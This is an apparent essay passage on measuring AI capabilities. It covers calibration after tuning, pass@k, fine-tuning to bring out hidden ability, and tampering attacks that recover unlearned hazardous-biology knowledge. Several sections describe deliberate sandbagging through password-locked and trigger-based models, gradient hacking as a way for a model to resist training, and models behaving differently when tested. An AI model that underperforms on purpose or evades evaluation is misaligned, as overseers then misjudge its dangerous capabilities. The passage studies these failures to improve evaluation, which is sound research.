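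In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six such models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four options and ran the tuned versions in the usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
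|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in every model, mostly because of the tuning itself and only slightly because of the chat format. But accuracy rose in every model too, so these results don't show that miscalibration was lowering scores. Similarly, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reduced the overconfidence by changing the training targets slightly, with almost no effect on accuracy.

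How much fine-tuning harms calibration depends on the method. Pre-training penalises miscalibration. If a model is 70 per cent confident on questions where it is right 60 per cent of the time, it can lower its training loss by becoming less confident. Supervised fine-tuning usually has the same kind of loss, but a reward for correct answers does not penalise miscalibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best way to maximise this reward is to put all the probability on one correct response, unless something in the training preserves variety. In the paper's experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

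Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation in more than 650 experiments with free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many tuned models were overconfident. In one family of models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed much better calibrated than the one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) likewise reports that, in versions of Qwen3-4B trained on identical data, supervised fine-tuning gave good calibration, and both reinforcement learning and DPO made it worse.

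Instruction tuning does not always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on identifying what a user wants. Five became less calibrated and three became better calibrated, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.173 to 0.066. For long generated texts, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, based on how unpredictable the text is, and finds that instruction tuning reduced the error in most of the model families it tested.

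A base model's confidence is also an uncertain guide to that of its tuned versions. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on nine mixtures of data, fine-tuned them all on the same examples and measured their confidence on 20 benchmarks. They then checked whether the mixtures that gave higher confidence before tuning still did so afterwards. The average correlation was about 0.68 for models with 240 million weights but only 0.39 for models with a billion, although accuracy carried over better in the larger ones. Tuning had little effect on the correlation between confidence and accuracy across benchmarks, which was strong for science questions and slightly negative for common sense. However, this correlation would miss a model that was 20 points too confident on everything. The study also covered only two sizes of small model and no reinforcement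 learning, so it is a weak basis for predictions about Claude or GPT.

### How the score falls

Multiple-choice tests are vulnerable because many evaluators read the answer from the model's first token. Tuned models often begin with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure". Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense cite evidence that first-token probabilities then match the models' real accuracy poorly. Letting the model write out a full answer avoids this problem, but not the kind of offset in the four-option example.

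Many tests take a single greedy answer, meaning the model always picks the most probable next token. This turns small differences in probability into large differences in score. A model that gives 49 per cent to the right answer and 51 per cent to one wrong answer on every question scores zero. A tuned version that moves two points of probability from the wrong answer to the right one scores 100.

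Sampling one answer at random has a different weakness, because it can understate what a model can do. Nakkiran and colleagues studied base models that reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems. The most common of 50 answers was almost always right, but it had only a weak plurality, so a single random answer would have made the models look considerably worse at mathematics than they were.

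Tuning also changes how readily a model guesses. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), models attempt far more factual questions after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a version that guesses less can score lower than one that guesses more but is no more capable.

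Even training a model to state its uncertainty accurately can lower its score. Ma and colleagues tested two methods that reward calibration and correctness together, and both produced less accurate models than ordinary reinforcement learning, by about 4 and 3 points averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. A developer who used one of these methods for its release version would be testing a model that is weaker at mathematics than the same data could have produced. Ma and colleagues avoided this loss by training the answer and the stated confidence separately, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a method that improved both accuracy and calibration.

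### Rare successes

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at each task. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If a model succeeds at a task 0.2 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing no success in 50 attempts is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90 per cent. Most evaluators would therefore record that the model can't do the task. Someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one success.

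Tuning can raise a model's success rate without making it better at any part of the work. Suppose only one approach works, and the model tries it in 1 attempt out of 100 and succeeds in 20 per cent of those tries. Its overall success rate is then 0.2 per cent. If another tuned version tries the approach in half its attempts but carries it out no better, its success rate is 10 per cent, and 50 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

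Overconfidence can make successes rarer too. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent. Ten samples then have an 89 per cent chance of including the right answer. If tuning multiplies the logits by 3, the odds against the right answer rise from 4:1 to 64:1, and the chance that ten samples include it falls to 14 per cent. The greedy answer is wrong in both cases, so a test using only greedy answers would show no difference.

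A single-attempt score therefore says little about pass@k. A model that has a 10 per cent chance on every task in a benchmark and a model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never the rest both average 10 per cent. With 50 attempts, the first solves about 99.5 per cent of the tasks and the second still solves 10. Evaluators can distinguish them by running each task many times. From *n* attempts with *c* successes, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is

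*1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The formula needs *n* to be at least as large as *k*, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate pass@1,000 from 50 attempts.

### Can sampling or recalibration repair the estimate?

For some tests, sampling more answers or recalibrating the model is an easy fix for these problems. Repeated sampling works well when attempts take little compute, a program can check each one, and the evaluator makes at least as many attempts as an attacker would. Many tests of whether a model can find software flaws come close to meeting these conditions, because an exploit either runs or doesn't. If a model fails 3,000 independent attempts at such a task, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on its success rate.

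Without an automatic check, someone has to pick out the good answer, and the model's own confidence may not help. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems and sampled many solutions from each. When they took the most common answer, the version trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 59.8 per cent and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 57.4. When they counted only the tenth of solutions in which the model was most confident, the supervised version fell to 54.4 per cent and the reinforcement-trained version rose to 62.8. An evaluator who applied either rule to both versions would have underestimated one of them.

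Asking a model to judge its own answers can also mislead. The six tuned models in the study by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's, depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence.

Repeated sampling works least well on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task in 0.08 per cent of attempts. An evaluator would need about 3,750 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one success. If each attempt took 24 hours, as runs did in Anthropic's protein-design trial, that would be about ten years of running time, though many attempts could run at once. Another version that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would complete the task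 in 12 per cent of attempts.

Recalibration covers several corrections, most of which can't raise a score. Dividing all the logits by the same number fixes overconfidence but doesn't change the top answer. It helps with repeated sampling because less probable answers appear more often. In the example with odds of 64 to 1, dividing by 3 would restore the less probable answer's original 20 per cent. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses the base model to correct a tuned model's confidence without changing its weights. This would make the tuned model's probabilities more trustworthy, but according to the paper it adds no capabilities.

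To change a model's answers, an evaluator has to shift some options relative to others, which requires knowing which ones the tuning pushed down. Even though Mai and colleagues knew exactly which classes were missing from their tuning data, one of their two ways of setting the constant recovered less than half of the lost accuracy on VTAB and about half on Office-Home. A correction that works for one checkpoint also may not work for others. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that a single pass through the data during supervised fine-tuning could considerably change how well various confidence scores separated good outputs from bad ones.

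For multiple-choice questions and short tasks with automatic checks, a careful evaluator can bring the measured score *m* close to *s(t)*, the best that the tested weights can do. For long tasks, neither remedy is reliable, and the evaluator may have to fine-tune the model to find out whether rare successes can become common.

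## Fine-tuning as a way to find hidden ability

Fine-tuning can take a model from succeeding at a task once in a thousand attempts to succeeding most of the time. An evaluator who trains the tested version on examples of a task, then measures it on new examples, should therefore get closer to its real ability than one who only writes prompts. But a low score after training may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the training failed to bring it out. With an ordinary model, the evaluator can't tell which, because nobody knows what the model could have scored.

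Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by building models whose hidden ability they already knew. These "password-locked" models answer well when the prompt contains a particular phrase and badly when it doesn't. The researchers tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning the models without the phrase, then compared the resulting scores with those the models get when given the phrase.

### How the researchers locked the models

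For each task, the researchers started with a strong model and a weak one. The strong model had about 7 billion weights, and for most tasks they had already trained it to do well. In three of the four main tasks, the weak model was much smaller, with about a billion weights. They trained the weak model to imitate the strong model's answers so that it would make a real but poor attempt at each problem.

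They then took a fresh copy of the strong model's base model and trained it on

*D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(x with password, strong answer to x)}*

where *x* stands for a problem. The problems in both halves come from the same collection, so only the password tells the model which standard of answer to give. The score with the password is the ceiling, and a perfect method of elicitation would reach it without the password.

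The researchers used separate sets of problems to lock the model, to try to unlock it and to measure the result. An unlocked model therefore couldn't score well by remembering answers from the unlocking stage. The score was the share of problems the model got right with a single greedy answer to each.

| Task | Problems | Base of the locked model | Source of good examples | Recovery without the password |
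|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling, with very few examples |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4 | Close to the ceiling, with very few examples |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Reference explanations | Fast at first, but stopped well below the ceiling |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Correct answers | Close to the ceiling after a few hundred examples |

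On the three tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than 4. The researchers think MMLU needed more examples because its answers are so short. A correct letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, and a model can easily memorise it. A complete program shows the model far more about the standard of answer the trainer wants.

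The most instructive failure was on explaining faulty code, where training on the reference explanations never brought the locked model up to the ceiling. This is probably because the researchers had trained the strong model by reinforcement learning, which works better on this task than supervised fine-tuning on the references. Training on the strong model's explanations brought the locked model very close to the ceiling, but an evaluator in a real test wouldn't have those explanations, because they come from the ability the evaluator is trying to find.

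Training on one kind of task also unlocked performance on others. After training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, the models recovered fully on the others. On MMLU, the effect on other subjects varied by subject. When the researchers locked one model on both programming and mathematics, training on examples of either restored both, even if each had its own password. If this held generally, evaluators could unlock a dangerous skill for testing by training the model on harmless tasks.

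One objection is that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, so more fine-tuning can easily remove a lock that fine-tuning added. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models, of 18 million weights, which learned to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent as models locked afterwards, but this was still not many.

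Another sign that these locks are weak is that training on the weak model's answers slightly raised the locked model's score on two of the four main tasks, even though those answers don't demonstrate the hidden ability. This gain was small compared with the gain from good examples, and the researchers were able to remove it on MMLU.

### When nobody can write good examples

Few people can demonstrate a new kind of cyberattack, so an evaluator may have to use examples from an amateur or an older model. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their full ability, and adding examples didn't close the gap. An evaluator who saw the score level off could easily conclude that the model had reached its limit, when the quality of the examples was limiting the score. The researchers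 point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for biological and cyber capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

An evaluator who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning instead. In the simplest method the researchers tried, they had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse in mathematics, because a locked model imitating a one-billion-parameter model hardly ever solved a problem by chance.

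The starting point matters a lot because it determines how many correct answers a round produces. If the locked model is right 10 per cent of the time, a round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. If it is right 0.1 per cent of the time, there is a 53 per cent chance that the round produces no correct answers, and even when it produces one, the other 63 answers in the training set are wrong. Starting with mediocre examples and then switching to reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps.

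The experiment probably makes reinforcement learning look more dependable than it would be in practice. The weak model had learned from the strong one's answers, which left traces of good behaviour that reinforcement learning could build on. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the hidden ability, so it may have been easier to bring out than one a model picked up by accident in pre-training and never used. For that reason, Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging.

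This limit is a problem for developers because most low scores on current models probably have ordinary causes, such as an unfamiliar task or poor tools, and the evidence from password-locked models is weaker for those cases.

### Fine-tuning against the best prompts

Another kind of experiment compares fine-tuning with determined prompting on models from which researchers have tried to remove specific knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest, on copies of one chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They targeted biology that could help with weapons. They applied eight unlearning methods, took eight checkpoints from each, and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models.

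They then tried to get the knowledge back in 11 ways. Five used the prompt, and six used tampering, which changes the model's weights or internal signals. The researchers designed each attack to work on any question, because a prompt built around one question might lead a model that knew nothing to give the right answer. They measured success on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

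The table uses the best checkpoint from each unlearning method. TAR, which specifically trains models to withstand later tampering, differs from the other seven methods.

| Score on WMDP-Bio (%) | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Seven unlearning methods | 24–32 | 27–39 | 57–71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of what prompting can achieve. They also tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Only some of the researchers knew how it worked, so it stood in for a prompt method that an evaluator hasn't thought of. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models,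 so the share of exceptions rose from under 2 per cent with the original prompt attacks to nearly 8 per cent with the new one.

Even these figures may overstate the advantage of fine-tuning. The 65 models are mostly successive snapshots of eight training runs on one original, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. On the original model, which had nothing removed, the best prompt attack reached 75 per cent and the best tampering attack 71. The difference is small, but if tampering gave an upper bound, its best attack would have scored at least as high as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning seems very effective at restoring abilities that earlier training suppressed, but it has less of an advantage on a model with nothing suppressed, which is the kind many evaluators test.

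The researchers ran similar tests on nine versions of the same chatbot that other people had tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests robustly. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to succeed more often than prompting attacks. With only nine models, the researchers found no clear correlation between the success of the two kinds of attack.

All the unlearning methods that left the model generally useful lost more than 30 points of their effect within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. TAR resisted almost all the fine-tuning attacks, but the resulting model often had difficulty writing fluently. With an unlearned model, unlike a password-locked one, it is unclear whether the later training uncovered the old knowledge or taught it again. But 16 steps is very little training for learning a subject, so much of the knowledge was probably still there.

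### What a score after fine-tuning bounds

Call the evaluator's score after fine-tuning *f*. If the training brought out everything that prompts could have brought out, *f* is at least as high as *s(t)*, the best score obtainable from the tested weights. But the newly trained model is also one of the reachable versions, for anyone with enough data and compute to repeat the training. Its score therefore can't exceed *M*, the highest score that any reachable version can get. Putting these together gives

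*m ≤ s(t) ≤ f ≤ M*

The experiments support the middle inequality, with exceptions. The same number can therefore serve as an upper estimate of what people can get from the tested version by prompting it and a lower bound on what they can get by training it.

In the earlier example, danger began at 50 per cent. The tested version scored 20, but better tools would have taken it to 35, and better tuning to 55. Suppose the evaluator fine-tunes the model, gives it good tools and gets 40. A developer whose customers can only write prompts would be right to find this reassuring. But if the developer published the weights because of that score, somebody else could tune the model past the threshold.

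Che and colleagues found gaps of this kind. After representation rerouting, the most successful of the unlearning methods, the model scored 28 per cent under the best prompt attack and 66 per cent under the best tampering attack. A developer who tested the unlearned model only with excellent prompts would have been right about users who can only prompt, but would have underestimated what people who hold the weights could do by at least 38 points. Using 66 per cent as the estimate for a closed model would have been safe, but would have greatly exaggerated what its users could do.

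The middle inequality also depends on tools, so the tuned model needs to be tested with the best available ones, just as the original does. Fine-tuning does not show what a model could gain from a web browser, a debugger or better control software, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator who had fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo to exploit buffer overflows without Project Naptime's scaffolding could have found little improvement and set a bound that users would soon have exceeded.

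One round of fine-tuning also doesn't come close to measuring *M*. Measuring it requires searching for the most dangerous tuning one can find. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them.

### Whether a model could resist the training

A model that sandbags on purpose is a harder case than the passive models discussed so far, and fine-tuning is the standard way to deal with it. A deliberately bad answer has no effect on the model in a test that uses only prompts, but in supervised fine-tuning every bad answer leads to a change in the weights that makes a good one more likely. If the evaluator divides the tasks at random, trains on one part and tests on the other, a habit of underperforming should show up in both parts before training and disappear from both afterward.

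The model could keep the habit only by influencing how training changes its own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking. This would seem to require detailed knowledge of how each possible change would affect its reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs a stronger assumption, because it can reward only answers that the model produces. If the model never tries the approach that works, whether by deliberate policy or bad luck, training can't reinforce it.

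Some researchers hypothesize more generally that if a model can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can nearly always get the model to do it. A weaker version covers only tasks that people can do themselves, and is easier to believe because those people can supply examples for supervised training. The difference is considerable for dangerous capabilities, since an evaluator who can see at once whether an exploit works against a well-defended browser may have no idea how to write one.

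Either version would allow rare exceptions, so if a model scored low on a task, an evaluator would need to know whether that task was one of the exceptions.

Redwood Research breaks the argument for capability-specific fine-tuning into premises that a developer would have to defend:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming during training leads to a higher loss or a lower reward.
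3. When it does, the training removes the underperformance.

The usual defence of premise 1 is that tasks are divided at random, but this works well only if there are many tasks. In the essay's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in each set. If the model is underperforming on one task, there is an even chance that the task is in the test set and training never addresses the problem. If it is underperforming on two, the chance that both are in the test set is 22 per cent. With five such tasks among a hundred, the chance that all five are in the test set is about 3 per cent. Dangerous-capability tests often have few tasks because experts have to write each one.

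Premise 2 fails when the people who write the examples or grade the answers are worse at the task than the model. If a model writes a better attack plan but no grader can tell that it's better, the reward doesn't favour it. Humans can compensate for a while by spending a week on something that a model produces in five minutes. But a model may perform best when it works in a way that no human would choose. Redwood Research cites RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Training such an agent to copy the humans might make it perform worse.

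Premise 3 could fail in several ways, and the essay calls its own concerns "boring failures" in contrast to gradient hacking. Good examples are expensive, and there may not be enough of them. Training may also fail to remove rare underperformance, because it hardly affects the average score. If a model underperforms on one task in 200, correcting this raises its score by at most half a percentage point, yet the whole risk may lie in that task. A future model might also acquire some abilities over weeks of work on one project, without anyone having trained it to do so, and it is not obvious that a training run could bring out such abilities.

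Redwood Research applies similar reasoning to helpful-only versions. Training a model to follow all requests should remove an aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion would appear in many places during that training. The training is less likely to remove underperformance on a few tasks that it didn't include. Anthropic's "capability ceiling" for Claude Opus 5 could be too low for this reason.

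The essay argued that models of its time weren't capable enough to sandbag in such a targeted way. A developer could support this by showing that a model can't think of strategies for sandbagging, that its scores follow the trend from earlier models, and that it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as models normally do. This argument is less reassuring now. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues cited evidence that leading models behave differently when someone is testing them and can imitate less capable systems, although the researchers thought ordinary monitoring would probably still catch sandbagging by current models.

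The best evidence against gradient hacking comes from deliberate attempts to make models resist fine-tuning. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a short essay on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), argues from the example of TAR, the method in Che and colleagues' study. TAR's developers control the training data and procedure, and they adjust the weights so that later fine-tuning will have little effect. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning still undo the result. A model trying to resist from the inside has fewer options, because it can affect only its own internal signals and outputs. If developers can't find weights that withstand supervised fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability probably couldn't either.

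The argument's weak step is inferring that such weights are very hard to find because TAR can't find them. The essay acknowledges that current methods may just not be very good. Developers also usually apply TAR after the main training, whereas a tendency to resist could form earlier. Filtering hazardous material out of the pre-training data has produced much more lasting resistance, though the essay questions whether a model could come to resist in that way. The argument also covers only supervised fine-tuning on tasks with known answers, not reinforcement learning, which evaluators of the most advanced tasks will depend on.

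In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) rate password-locked models as not robust to training and their own newer test model as partly robust. Hidden abilities may therefore have been easy to recover in 2024 partly because the test cases were easy. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still uses a password-locked model, along with a variant that its researchers made harder to unlock.

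### Testing without knowing the answer

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an evaluator normally doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a game to reproduce that situation. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were harmless. A blue team, not told which was which, had to find the sandbagging models.

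In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined the models' internal signals. It judged one of the five models correctly and reported being confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Prompting was particularly misleading because harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task.

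In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune. For each task, it took one transcript of a stronger model succeeding, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation. This exposed Cedar, which had been underperforming on most tasks, and helped clear one of the harmless models. The final result was two out of five, partly because the team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's weak task, a set of hacking puzzles in a sandbox. The method worked there too when the researchers tried it after the game.

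| Type of fine-tuning | Cedar (underperformed on most tasks) | Oak (underperformed on hacking puzzles) | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example from the same task | Rose above its unlocked score | Rose by about 36 points | Sometimes rose by 10 points or more |
| One example from a different task | Usually rose strongly | Almost no change on the puzzles | The known harmless model sometimes rose |
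| Training to answer harmful requests | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Training a model on one task can unlock an ability it hides on another, but this doesn't work for every model. A single example from a science test raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not raise its score on the puzzles. An evaluator who trains only on harmless substitutes may therefore miss an ability that a model withholds only on the dangerous task.

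In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on harmful requests quickly removed the model's refusals, but its performance on most tasks fell. This is also evidence against relying on tests of a helpful-only version alone. They note that earlier studies had more success with such training, often using requests much closer to the tests.

Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by 36 points, but including its trigger in the prompt raised it by only 13. Fine-tuning therefore took Oak about 23 points beyond the level that the red team had hidden. Treating the whole rise as sandbagging would overestimate the sandbagging almost threefold. Some of the extra 23 points may have come from ordinary abilities that the usual prompt didn't bring out, and some from the training itself. Keeping the best of several checkpoints also pushes the figure up. In the extreme case of tic-tac-toe, nearly all the models approached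 a perfect score after training because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves in the example.

This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging, because a model that isn't sandbagging may improve as much as one that is. It matters much less to a developer who only wants a cautious capability score and can use the higher score without finding out why the lower one was low. Taylor and colleagues suggest that eliciting full performance may be more practical than detecting sandbagging. For the near term, they recommend training models on examples of the evaluation task itself.

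The study's results may not extend to models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning, which might be harder to unlock than models that researchers have trained to underperform. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. The study included only ten models, counting those in a trial game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a success rate.

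The recommendation is also hard to follow for the tasks that worry developers most. A model trained to reason at length may do worse after copying the style of a different model, and for open-ended research there may be no good example to copy. Reinforcement learning is then the main alternative, but like repeated sampling, it needs a lot of compute on long tasks. If each attempt takes 24 hours, 50 rounds of 640 attempts would take almost 88 years of running time.

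## Over-parameterisation and the many solutions to one tuning task

Premise 2 is that differently tuned versions of a base model reach about the same ceiling. Over-parameterisation is a reason to doubt this. If someone tunes a model with eight billion weights on a few thousand examples, a vast number of weight settings fit the examples equally well, but those settings may score differently on a dangerous task.

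### Two weights and one example

The smallest case has two weights:

*f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*

Suppose the only tuning example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 4. Any pair of weights that adds up to 4 fits it perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard way of training, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Because both inputs are 1, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The starting weights therefore determine which solution training finds.

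| Starting weights | Weights after tuning | Answer for (1, 1) | Answer for (2, 2) | Answer for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| (−1, 3) | (0, 4) | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The three models give the same outputs when tested on inputs that resemble the tuning example, such as (2, 2). On (1, 0), each gives a different output, and the tuning data doesn't determine which is right.

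The format of the data also affects which solution gradient descent finds. Suppose the second input is a length in yards. Converting it to feet changes the example to (1, 3) but leaves the information and the answer, 4, the same. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent still fits the example perfectly, but it now ends at (0.4, 1.2), so the answer for (1, 0) is 0.4 instead of 2.

The order of the examples can also change the result. Suppose we add a second example, (1, 0) with the answer 1, and each step fits the current example exactly. Starting from (0, 0), the model ends one pass through the data at (1, 2) if the new example comes last and at (2.5, 1.5) if it comes first. More passes would bring both to (1, 3), but people often tune for only a few passes. In a real network, the two orders may never lead to the same weights, because every step also changes how the model responds to later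 examples.

A random seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Two people who tune the same base model on the same data can get different versions if their seeds differ.

### Equal on the tuning task, unequal elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

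One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the average length of an infection *D*. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, *β* − 1/*D*. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 days and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 days. About 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5 per cent with the second. The forecast depends on the value of *D* at which the fitting procedure starts.

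The same pattern appears in genetics. Researchers built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye that differed only in which of several near-duplicate genetic markers they used. All did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking on those patients correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking on other patients.

The best-known result for language models comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.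 For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

The 100 versions were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in the harder test, and nearly all the variation came from the sixth. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the versions using grammar and those using the shortcut are in separate low-error regions of the space of weights. A little more training on the same data would therefore be unlikely to turn one kind into the other.

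Some of the variation in scores between seeds is chance, because a test has a limited number of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 once this noise was removed. For the larger model, which is known to be unstable in tuning, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs scored substantially higher than a typical run. For a model like the smaller BERT, much of the best run's lead would disappear on new questions.

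Newer models seem more stable, at least on standard benchmarks. *Advantageous Parameter Expansion Training Makes Better Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores of 42.8, 43.2 and 43.1 for LLaMA2-7B after ordinary fine-tuning with three different seeds. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B versions tuned on random inputs had standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.8 points over three runs. However, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found significant variation on two collections of language tests, both in overall scores and in the answers to individual questions. Propensities can vary more. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model tuned with the same data and settings had a harmfulness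 score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

Most of the reassuring results come from three runs each, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says even that is rare for large models because each run is expensive. These results are also a poor guide to many safety tests. McCoy and colleagues' versions looked just as stable until they were tested on something the tuning data hadn't settled. Chatbot developers tune a model on conversations and then test it on exploits or virology, which is closer to that harder test.

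### A small spread around the wrong ceiling

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, separated the effect of the tuning seed from that of the base model. They pre-trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The pre-training data did not include the cities' coordinates. The pre-training runs differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5 per cent of each other. They then tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each tuning problem used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the main test mixed the two groups.

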